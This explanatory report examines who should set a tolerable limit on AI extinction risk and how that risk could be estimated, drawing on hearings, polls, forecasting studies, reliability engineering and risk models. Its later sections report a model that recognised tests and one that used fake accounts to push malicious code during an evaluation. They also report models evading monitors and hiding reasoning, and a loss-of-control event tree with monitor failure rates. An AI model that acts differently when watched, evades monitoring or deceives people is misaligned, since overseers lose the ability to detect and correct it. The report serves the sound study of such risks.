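On 5 October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". None of the four gave a number. The council had also summoned SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but it sent nobody. All 51 council members sat as a single committee for the first time since 2022, according to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*.

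Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), gave the fullest recorded answer. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Dwyer did not know the probability and did not think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer said OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called Dwyer's answer "flippant at best". BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* reports that Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not have the precise framework in front of him. Menin found it troubling that the companies could not quantify the risk.

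Dwyer's answer is more informative than Menin acknowledged, because it rules out a 1% chance of catastrophe, half of what Aaronson would accept. But a company that considers 1% unacceptable has to know whether its own risk is below 1%, so the percentage does matter. Dwyer also didn't say whether any risk below 1% would be acceptable, and Russell's limit is a million times lower. Under its own standard, OpenAI would judge whether its case was strong enough.

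Former employees were more willing to give estimates. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control on the current path. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, had publicly put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%, so some people inside these companies are willing to give numbers even if the representatives they send to a hearing are not.

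### Companies, regulators and legislatures

A company knows its systems better than any outsider, which makes it a necessary source of risk estimates. But it collects much of the profit from a release and bears only a tiny part of the risk of extinction, so it has a strong incentive to set a high limit, and competition adds to that incentive. The company's customers have agreed to use its product, but people who have never used AI are equally exposed to the risk.

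A national regulator can employ specialists, demand evidence and revise a limit as knowledge improves. Appointed officials can also settle on a number when informed people disagree, as the NRC did with its 0.1% figure. But they would still need the authority to choose how much risk of extinction a whole country should run, and a general instruction to keep the public safe seems a weak basis for that authority.

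Legislators have the best claim to accept this risk on everyone's behalf, because voters can remove them. A legislative vote does not give each citizen a veto, so it does not meet Hansson's standard for informed consent, but it is closer than a company board's decision to the collective consent Häggström wants. Few legislators could judge whether a model's risk is 10^-5 or 10^-7, so a legislature should probably debate and adopt the overall limit and have a regulator translate it into requirements for particular systems.

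New York's city council was considering ten AI bills, including one that would require third-party approval for AI systems in the city. Izaguirre explains that cities and states had stepped in because Congress had not acted and President Trump had signed an agreement on voluntary steps that largely left companies to police themselves. Anthropic's Logan Graham told the council that state and local governments had a role. A city council can ask useful questions, but it has little control over a model that a company trains and runs elsewhere.

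### What pollsters have asked the public

Before adopting a limit, a legislature could ask people what chance of catastrophe they would accept. Surveys that include this question are hard to find. Most measure how likely or how worrying people think the danger is, which does not show what probability they would tolerate. A person who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might consider that intolerable, or might accept it in exchange for a cure for cancer.

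Even surveys that use percentages are poorly suited to finding a limit. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction within the next ten or twenty years. They answered on a slider from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. If the same slider were used to ask what risk is acceptable, respondents could not choose anything between 0% and 1%, where most of the proposed limits lie.

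A poll by Public First for Politico came closer, by asking about a trade-off. It ran online from 13 to 15 September 2026, and Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report from a Russian state news agency, gives the results without the sample size:

| Choice offered to Americans | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or an American lead | 43% would accept the US falling behind other countries to make AI safer | 37% would take the risk for an American lead |
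| Pausing or continuing | 48% supported a pause in developing more advanced systems | 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits |

Neither question gave a probability, so the answers are compatible with almost any limit. But they show that any policy a government chose would go against the wishes of about a third of the public or more.

In the same poll, 78% saw some risk of AI destroying humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Both findings are about how people see the danger, so they should be kept separate from the trade-offs in the table. Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which is better evidence about who should set a limit than about what the limit should be.

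A more useful survey would describe a specific benefit, offer limits such as one in 1,000, one in a million and one in 100 million, and explain each with a familiar comparison. Many people struggle to distinguish very small probabilities, so researchers would need to check whether rewording the question changed the answers. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence for several days before deciding, might give more considered answers, but from far fewer people.

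### One country's limit and everyone else's risk

A government that licenses a dangerous AI system also accepts the risk for foreigners, who can't vote in its elections. If it counted only its own citizens' lives, it would choose a much higher limit. The United States has about 340 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, a benefit of $1 trillion a year to Americans would justify a yearly extinction risk of about 3 × 10^-4, 24 times the limit if everyone in the world were counted. A country of five million people that earned the same amount would break even at a risk of 2% a year, or 160 million expected deaths a year worldwide. Small countries could therefore gain by using lax rules to attract developers.

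A limit on individual risk avoids this distortion. Extinction would kill citizens and foreigners alike, so a country that limited each citizen's risk of dying in such an event to 10^-6 a year would protect everyone else equally from its AI developers. That country would still choose the limit, and people elsewhere might reasonably want a lower one.

An international body could give them a say, but it would face Hansson's dilemma again, with governments in place of individuals. If every government had a veto, any one of them could block a system or a limit, whichever needed approval. If a majority decided, people in the outvoted countries would bear a risk their governments had rejected. Voting by country would give a citizen of Iceland far more influence than a citizen of India, while voting by population would give a few large countries most of the power. Khlaaf and Myers West note that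 efforts at the United Nations have not yet produced agreed risk tolerances for AI.

Without such an agreement, a government may doubt that it should restrain its own developers while a rival's continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued at the New York hearing that Americans should not let their own companies risk their lives, even if China might later risk them too. His argument is persuasive if the two risks add together, or if restraint gives governments time to negotiate. It is weaker if the rival would build an equally dangerous system just as soon, because restraint would then change who imposed the risk without making anyone much safer.

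## How reliable expert probabilities of extinction are

Whoever sets the limit, a regulator needs an estimate of the actual risk to compare with it. For extinction from AI, the available estimates are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. Since 2022, researchers have asked thousands of people for their estimates, and the answers range from zero to near certainty.

### A tournament between specialists and forecasters

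The most detailed study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war or biological risks. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants first answered alone, then debated online in teams, and could win cash prizes for explanations their teammates found useful.

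AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

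Four months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. The experts' median began at 6% and the superforecasters' at 0.5%, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *#200*, 2024). By the end, the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced little risk of an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

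Neither group was a random sample. Commenters on the institute's announcement noted that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to preventing extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A broader sample might have lowered the experts' median, though nobody knows by how much.

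### Surveys that ask about other events

The largest surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Different respondents received different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% among those asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% among those asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI.

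Those medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general. A smaller survey by AI Impacts in 2022 had found the same two medians. Respondents probably gave the more specific event a higher probability because mentioning a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements rather than giving probabilities, and their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other saw it as an agent likely to develop a drive to preserve itself. About 77% agreed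 that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstate them.

Field found that respondents who knew less about AI safety research tended to worry less, and suggested that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. The evidence for this is weak, because familiarity with one central concept had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, and worried people may read more about the subject.

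The newest figures come from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' forecasts without either assumption as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Most such catastrophes would leave survivors, so these figures are too high to serve as extinction estimates.

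### What individual experts have claimed

Statements by prominent individuals in late 2026 are more alarming, but they also cover different events. Hubinger put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. That is at least five times the institute's expert figure for a much less severe event by 2050.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November he gave two numbers (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*), but neither is a probability of extinction.

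| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, AI experts | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| XPT, superforecasters | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similar loss of power | None given | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same, through loss of control | None given | 10% |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
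| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if developers build as fast as they can | None given | About 50% |
| Christiano | Misaligned AI disrupts a person's life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year | About 20% |

Secondary sources sometimes change the outcome or deadline that an expert's estimate refers to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of ...". The institute's September 2026 article reports this as a 25% chance of human extinction. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but then gives his deadline as 2030. A regulator that collected estimates from press reports could therefore be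 comparing probabilities for outcomes or deadlines that the experts never gave.

### Why nobody can check the numbers

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days should see rain on about 30 of them. Anyone can compare the forecasts with the results, and the forecaster can learn from the errors. A forecast of extinction concerns a single event, and there are no earlier human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

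Very small probabilities can be estimated reliably when there are enough past cases. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood as one in 8 million. Statisticians can know this because about 300 million people run the risk every year and nearly 40 of them die. Risks such as a war with North Korea have no comparable group of past cases, and neither does extinction from AI.

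Rewarding forecasters for accuracy does not help much either. Tournaments usually score forecasts by the square of the error, so a 30% forecast of rain on a dry day receives a penalty of 0.09 points. Suppose one person gives extinction a probability of one in 1,000 and another gives one in a million. If humanity survives, their penalties are 10^-6 and 10^-12 points, a difference too small to motivate anyone. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to reward. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) acknowledge that the research on superforecasting was never meant to assess extreme risks. It needed questions that would be resolved soon.

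Researchers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whom to trust about the long term. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had also put only a 2.3% chance on AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These results are a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk less weight. But across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about extinction.

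Another project by the institute suggests that results in the next few years won't settle the disagreement. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the problem and searched for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that answering the best of these questions would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

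Much of their disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics' figure averages more than 3 × 10^-4 a year, about twenty times the yearly rate implied by their estimate for this century. A regulator could therefore get a very different yearly risk from the same people by asking about a different period.

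### One in X

The format in which people give an estimate can change it even more than the period it covers. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as one in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and asked them to express the risk as "1 in X". Their median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

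The effect is large enough to change whether the estimated risk meets Russell's limit of 10^-8 a year. A 2% risk spread over the 78 years to 2100 is about 3 × 10^-4 a year, more than 20,000 times the limit. A risk of one in 30 million over the same period is about 4 × 10^-10 a year, well below the limit.

The second answer is not necessarily better. The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. When it later removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Readers can also misunderstand the "1 in X" format by mistaking a larger X for a larger risk, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023).

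Using percentages can lead people to give a higher probability than they mean. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. People often use percentages for elections and weather, where 15% is a low number. Someone who wants to express a remote possibility may choose 1% without considering one in 10,000.

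As of 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on these groups because experts had already formed views and superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If experts' answers fell by a factor of 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%.

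Researchers can test how well people estimate small probabilities by asking about risks such as bee stings or lightning, for which statistics exist. Someone could do well on such a test and still know nothing about the danger from AI. There is no good evidence that anyone, expert or not, can distinguish an extinction risk of 10^-8 from one of 10^-6 by judgement alone.

### Whether policy should use the estimates

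Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by using a well-tested model, as astronomers do for asteroids. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar events to count and no well-tested model. They conclude that these forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" (quoted in Shendruk).

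They add that a good record of predicting other events does not establish skill at predicting extinction, since nobody can measure that skill. Their political argument, which resembles Scanlon's test, is that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

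Some of the people who give estimates have some doubts about their reliability. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone offering such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The economist Tim Harford (2026) is also sceptical. In *The problem with P(doom)*, he describes making up a number as an alternative to keeping track of all the complications.

Karger replies that officials already rely on forecasts when they decide how seriously to take a danger, but seldom state them. On a cost-benefit view, a regulator that approves a system worth $1 trillion a year is acting as if the yearly risk of extinction were below the break-even figure of 1.25 × 10^-5. Stating the number lets critics attack it. But this argument shows only that a regulator cannot avoid making a judgement, not that any published estimate is accurate. A regulator might also have reasons for its decision that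 do not involve cost-benefit analysis.

Estimates can also be useful for comparing risks when their absolute levels are doubtful. In the tournament, the median superforecaster thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100 (0.38% against 0.074%). The specialists' medians had almost the same ratio (3% against 0.55%), although their absolute figures were about eight times higher. If people exaggerate all small probabilities to a similar degree, the comparison may still hold. It could help a government divide its spending between the two risks, but it would not show whether either was tolerable.

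People may also agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that do not depend on one estimate. It is less useful to someone who wants a numerical limit, because applying a limit requires an estimate to compare with it.

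### What formal elicitation could repair

Engineers have long had to use expert judgement where data are missing, and they have developed procedures for collecting it, known as structured expert elicitation. An organiser defines each quantity precisely, trains the experts in probability, gives everyone the same evidence, and records their reasoning along with their answers. In the geopolitical forecasting tournaments described in *Developing expert political judgment*, less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6–11%.

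Roger Cooke, a mathematician at TU Delft, devised a widely used method of weighting the experts. It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers calibration questions, to which the organiser knows the answers and the experts do not. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
2. The organiser counts how often the true values fall where they should. With 20 questions, about 18 should be inside the ranges. An expert who gets only ten inside is badly overconfident.
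3. The organiser also measures how informative the answers are, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges.
4. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.
5. The organiser applies these weights to the experts' answers about the quantity of interest.

Nuclear regulators use expert elicitation mostly for parts of a larger calculation. For a 1990 study of five American plants, the NRC asked panels of experts about quantities such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. In nuclear assessments of earthquake hazards, experts challenge each other's models and then represent the full range of defensible views, without forcing a consensus.

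These procedures could correct several faults in the AI surveys. An organiser could write one definition of extinction, set the time period, ask for each probability both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and make experts reconcile contradictory answers. Breaking the question into parts would also help. For example, experts could estimate how often a monitoring system misses a dangerous action, and testers could check some of those estimates.

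Weighting forecasts by accuracy would probably achieve less. It works when people who are accurate on the calibration questions are also accurate on the question of interest, and the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) give no sign that this holds for extinction. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) instead rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. On questions with known outcomes, they were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes themselves. In the XPT, participants who predicted others' views best also gave lower estimates of extinction. But this method rewards people for predicting the group's answer even when the group is wrong.

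AI systems may become useful members of such panels. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question. The institute already publishes AI forecasts of catastrophic risks, but nobody can score those forecasts on extinction either.

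The organiser must also choose how to combine the answers. Suppose nine experts put the yearly risk at 10^-8 and one puts it at 10%. The median is 10^-8, but the mean is 1%. The NRC uses the mean, which is the right choice for calculating expected deaths but lets one worried expert determine the result.

### Showing a breach and showing compliance

The table converts the estimates of extinction into average yearly risks and compares them with three of the limits discussed earlier.

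| Estimate | Average yearly risk | Limit of 10^-4 | Limit of 10^-6 | Limit of 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10^-2 | Above | Above | Above |
| XPT, AI experts | 4 × 10^-4 | Above | Above | Above |
| Public, in percentages | 3 × 10^-4 | Above | Above | Above |
| XPT, superforecasters | 5 × 10^-5 | Below | Above | Above |
| Public, as "1 in X" | 4 × 10^-10 | Below | Below | Below |

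A regulator with a limit of 10^-4 would need to know whether the experts or the superforecasters were right, because only the experts' median is above that limit. The answer would not matter at 10^-6, because even the superforecasters' median is 50 times that limit.

Some participants in the tournament gave estimates of 10^-6 a year or lower. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the answers, puts the fifth percentile for AI at about 1.2 × 10^-8 a year, even after excluding people who answered zero. So a small minority thought that AI met Russell's limit or came close. They might be right, but a regulator would need a strong reason to rely on their estimates alone.

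A regulator would find a breach even if it gave a high estimate only a little weight. If it thought there was a 1% chance that the AI experts' median was correct, and that AI otherwise posed no risk, the overall risk would be 4 × 10^-6 a year, four times the 10^-6 limit. To find that AI meets a limit of 10^-8, the regulator would have to be almost certain that all the high estimates are wrong. It could give the superforecasters' median no more than about a one-in-5,000 chance of being correct, and Hubinger's estimate no more than one in a million. The same difficulty arose with the colliders, where the chance that the argument was flawed exceeded the risk calculated from it.

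An expert panel cannot provide that much certainty. If 100 experts each estimated the yearly risk and the regulator took the mean, a single answer above one in a million would put the mean above 10^-8, even if the other 99 answered zero. Using the median would avoid this, but only by ignoring the experts who saw the most danger. A developer that could choose the panel would have an incentive to leave those experts out.

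The argument that the risk from AI exceeds a tolerable limit assumes that the experts' percentages mean roughly what they appear to mean. An effect as large as the one in the public survey would bring their median below 10^-8 a year. The estimates also cover all AI until 2100, including systems that nobody has designed yet, so they can show that AI development as a whole exceeds a limit without showing that a particular model does. A regulator deciding on one release would have to ask the panel about that release.

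## Showing that an AI system is below the limit

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would probably want more than a panel's opinion. The developer could offer test results, a model of how a disaster might happen, or a structured argument that draws on both. Engineers in other industries use all three, but they have long known that testing alone cannot establish very low probabilities.

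### How much testing a low limit needs

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failure in n trials can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. If 300 trials produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that a system's yearly risk is below 10^-6 would take about three million system-years without a failure.

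AI companies run many copies of a model at once, and a million copies would accumulate three million system-years in three years. But that record would only bound the risk from each copy. If each copy independently had a 10^-6 chance of causing human extinction in a year, the total chance for that year would be about 63%. A regulator that limits the total risk has to treat all the copies as one system, so three years of use count as three system-years, however many copies are running.

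The same arithmetic applies to flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a program that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

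Fixing errors as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed errors from a program one at a time. Between the first removal and the sixth, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

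Another common remedy is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. The calculated failure rate is very low only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates. A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another has the same problem, especially if the two models have similar training.

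Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A developer might therefore be able to test a narrow system that makes rare, simple decisions. But AI agents act continually, in situations too varied to sample in advance.

Also in 1993, the software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if someone with no prior view of a program's failure rate watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should put the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure at only about 50%. By the same reasoning, a year of safe operation gives roughly even odds of another safe year. A developer would need other evidence to claim much better odds.

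Specialists have not become more optimistic. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) advises simply giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

Engineers can sometimes claim a lower probability of failure by adding a second safety system that is simple enough to prove correct. Suppose the main program fails once in 10,000 uses, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the simple system contains any fault. If the main program's failures are independent of whether the simple system has a fault, the chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most one in 10 million. For AI, the simple system might be a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. The proof would show that the switch works, but not that anybody would realise in time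 that they needed to use it.

### When the system can recognise the test

The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a capable AI system might behave differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs of this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend.

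A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic looked for cases where this awareness affected a model's choices, using tools that read the model's internal activity during audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

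A test is useful only if a dangerous model is likely to fail it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If dangerous models fail the test 90% of the time and safe ones always pass, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. But if a dangerous model usually recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.5%. A thousand more tests of the same kind would add little, because the model would probably recognise those too.

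Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model reasoned that the people were not real.

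Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because their training improved or because they could tell they were being tested. Until someone settles that question, a regulator has little reason to treat the improvement as a reduction in risk.

### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

A risk model can estimate the chance of a disaster before one has happened. An AI developer could try to use event trees and fault trees, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors, to estimate the chance of losing control of a system. The event tree below is simplified and its numbers are invented. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

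| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A model tries to escape its developer's control during the year | 10^-1 |
| Monitoring fails to stop the attempt | 10^-2 |
| The escaped copies find enough computers and money to keep running | 10^-1 |
| Companies and governments fail to shut them down | 10^-2 |

Multiplying the four gives a yearly risk of 10^-6.

A fault tree can supply the figure for monitoring, which could fail because nobody had switched it on for that system, with a probability of 0.002. It could also fail because the automatic monitor missed the attempt (0.08) and the person who checks the logs missed it too (0.1). Analysts multiply when both failures have to happen and add when either is enough:

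0.002 + (0.08 × 0.1) = 0.01

This assumes that the monitor and the person make unrelated mistakes. If misleading notes that fooled the monitor always fooled the person too, the human check would add no protection, and the total would rise about eightfold, to 0.082.

Developers can measure some of these probabilities. For example, they can tell a model to escape from a simulated computer and count how often a monitor misses the attempt. UK AISI found that recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier models did when the monitor saw only their actions. Recent models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers would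 therefore have to measure the miss rate again for each new model. The last two steps in the table are much harder to test, because nobody can stage a realistic contest between an escaped AI system and the world's governments.

Errors in the steps multiply as well. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a calculated risk of 10^-6 could correspond to a true risk anywhere from 10^-10 to 10^-2. Either extreme would require all four errors to be in the same direction. If each figure is equally likely to be correct, ten times too low or ten times too high, and the errors are unrelated, there is a 19% chance that the true risk is at least a hundred times the calculated one. The mean risk is about 1.9 × 10^-4, because the high possibilities raise it far more than the low ones reduce it. A developer could therefore present its calculated risk as meeting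 a limit of 10^-6, while a regulator that used the mean, as the NRC does, would find the risk to be about 190 times the limit.

If one misjudgement of the model's abilities made all four figures wrong in the same direction, the mean would be even higher, at about 3 × 10^-3.

### Risk models built for AI

Most AI risk models are recent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns the nuclear and aerospace methods into a workbook for developers and regulators. Assessors list what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, then trace how each could lead to harm. They also start from possible harms and work back to the abilities each would require. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their assumptions. The workbook combines the results into a report card.

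A broad band shows the uncertainty in an estimate better than a precise figure does, but it does not reduce that uncertainty, and in the worked example each step was uncertain by a factor of ten. If a system's band runs from 10^-7 to 10^-5 and the limit is 10^-6, the regulator still has to decide whether the system passes.

Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why AI is harder to model than a power station. Engineers can divide an electricity grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but they cannot divide a neural network this way. An AI system might also fail in ways that no analyst had listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They add that many of the largest dangers arise when a competent system succeeds at something people do not want. An AI takeover would be a danger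 of this kind, unlike a reactor meltdown, which happens because parts stop working.

In another method, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI start from harms that already happen without AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios and divide each into a sequence of events.
2. Estimate how often the events happen, and how much harm they cause, without AI.
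3. Find test scores that indicate how much AI would change each figure.
4. Combine the figures statistically into an estimate of the total risk.

SaferAI's researchers have applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. AI could help them collect email addresses, write malicious code and compose convincing messages. Because such attacks are common, analysts can start with data on past attacks and estimate how much AI adds. But Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control is hard to measure because historical data is lacking.

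The review by Ziosi and colleagues lists unsolved problems without proposing solutions. Researchers do not agree on how to combine test results, incident reports and data on how people use AI into one model, or on how to report uncertainty without hiding it in a single score. They also have little guidance on turning capability test results into a level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can create a false sense of precision. Risk models can still help a regulator compare safeguards, but a developer that has to prove it meets a limit needs a reliable estimate of the total risk.

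### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), Max Tegmark's group tried to measure one part of the danger, the chance that a weaker AI system fails to control a stronger one. The group had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to evade that oversight. It rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven.

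The researchers gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight, then compared both with its general ability. They used the trends to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the stronger system were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
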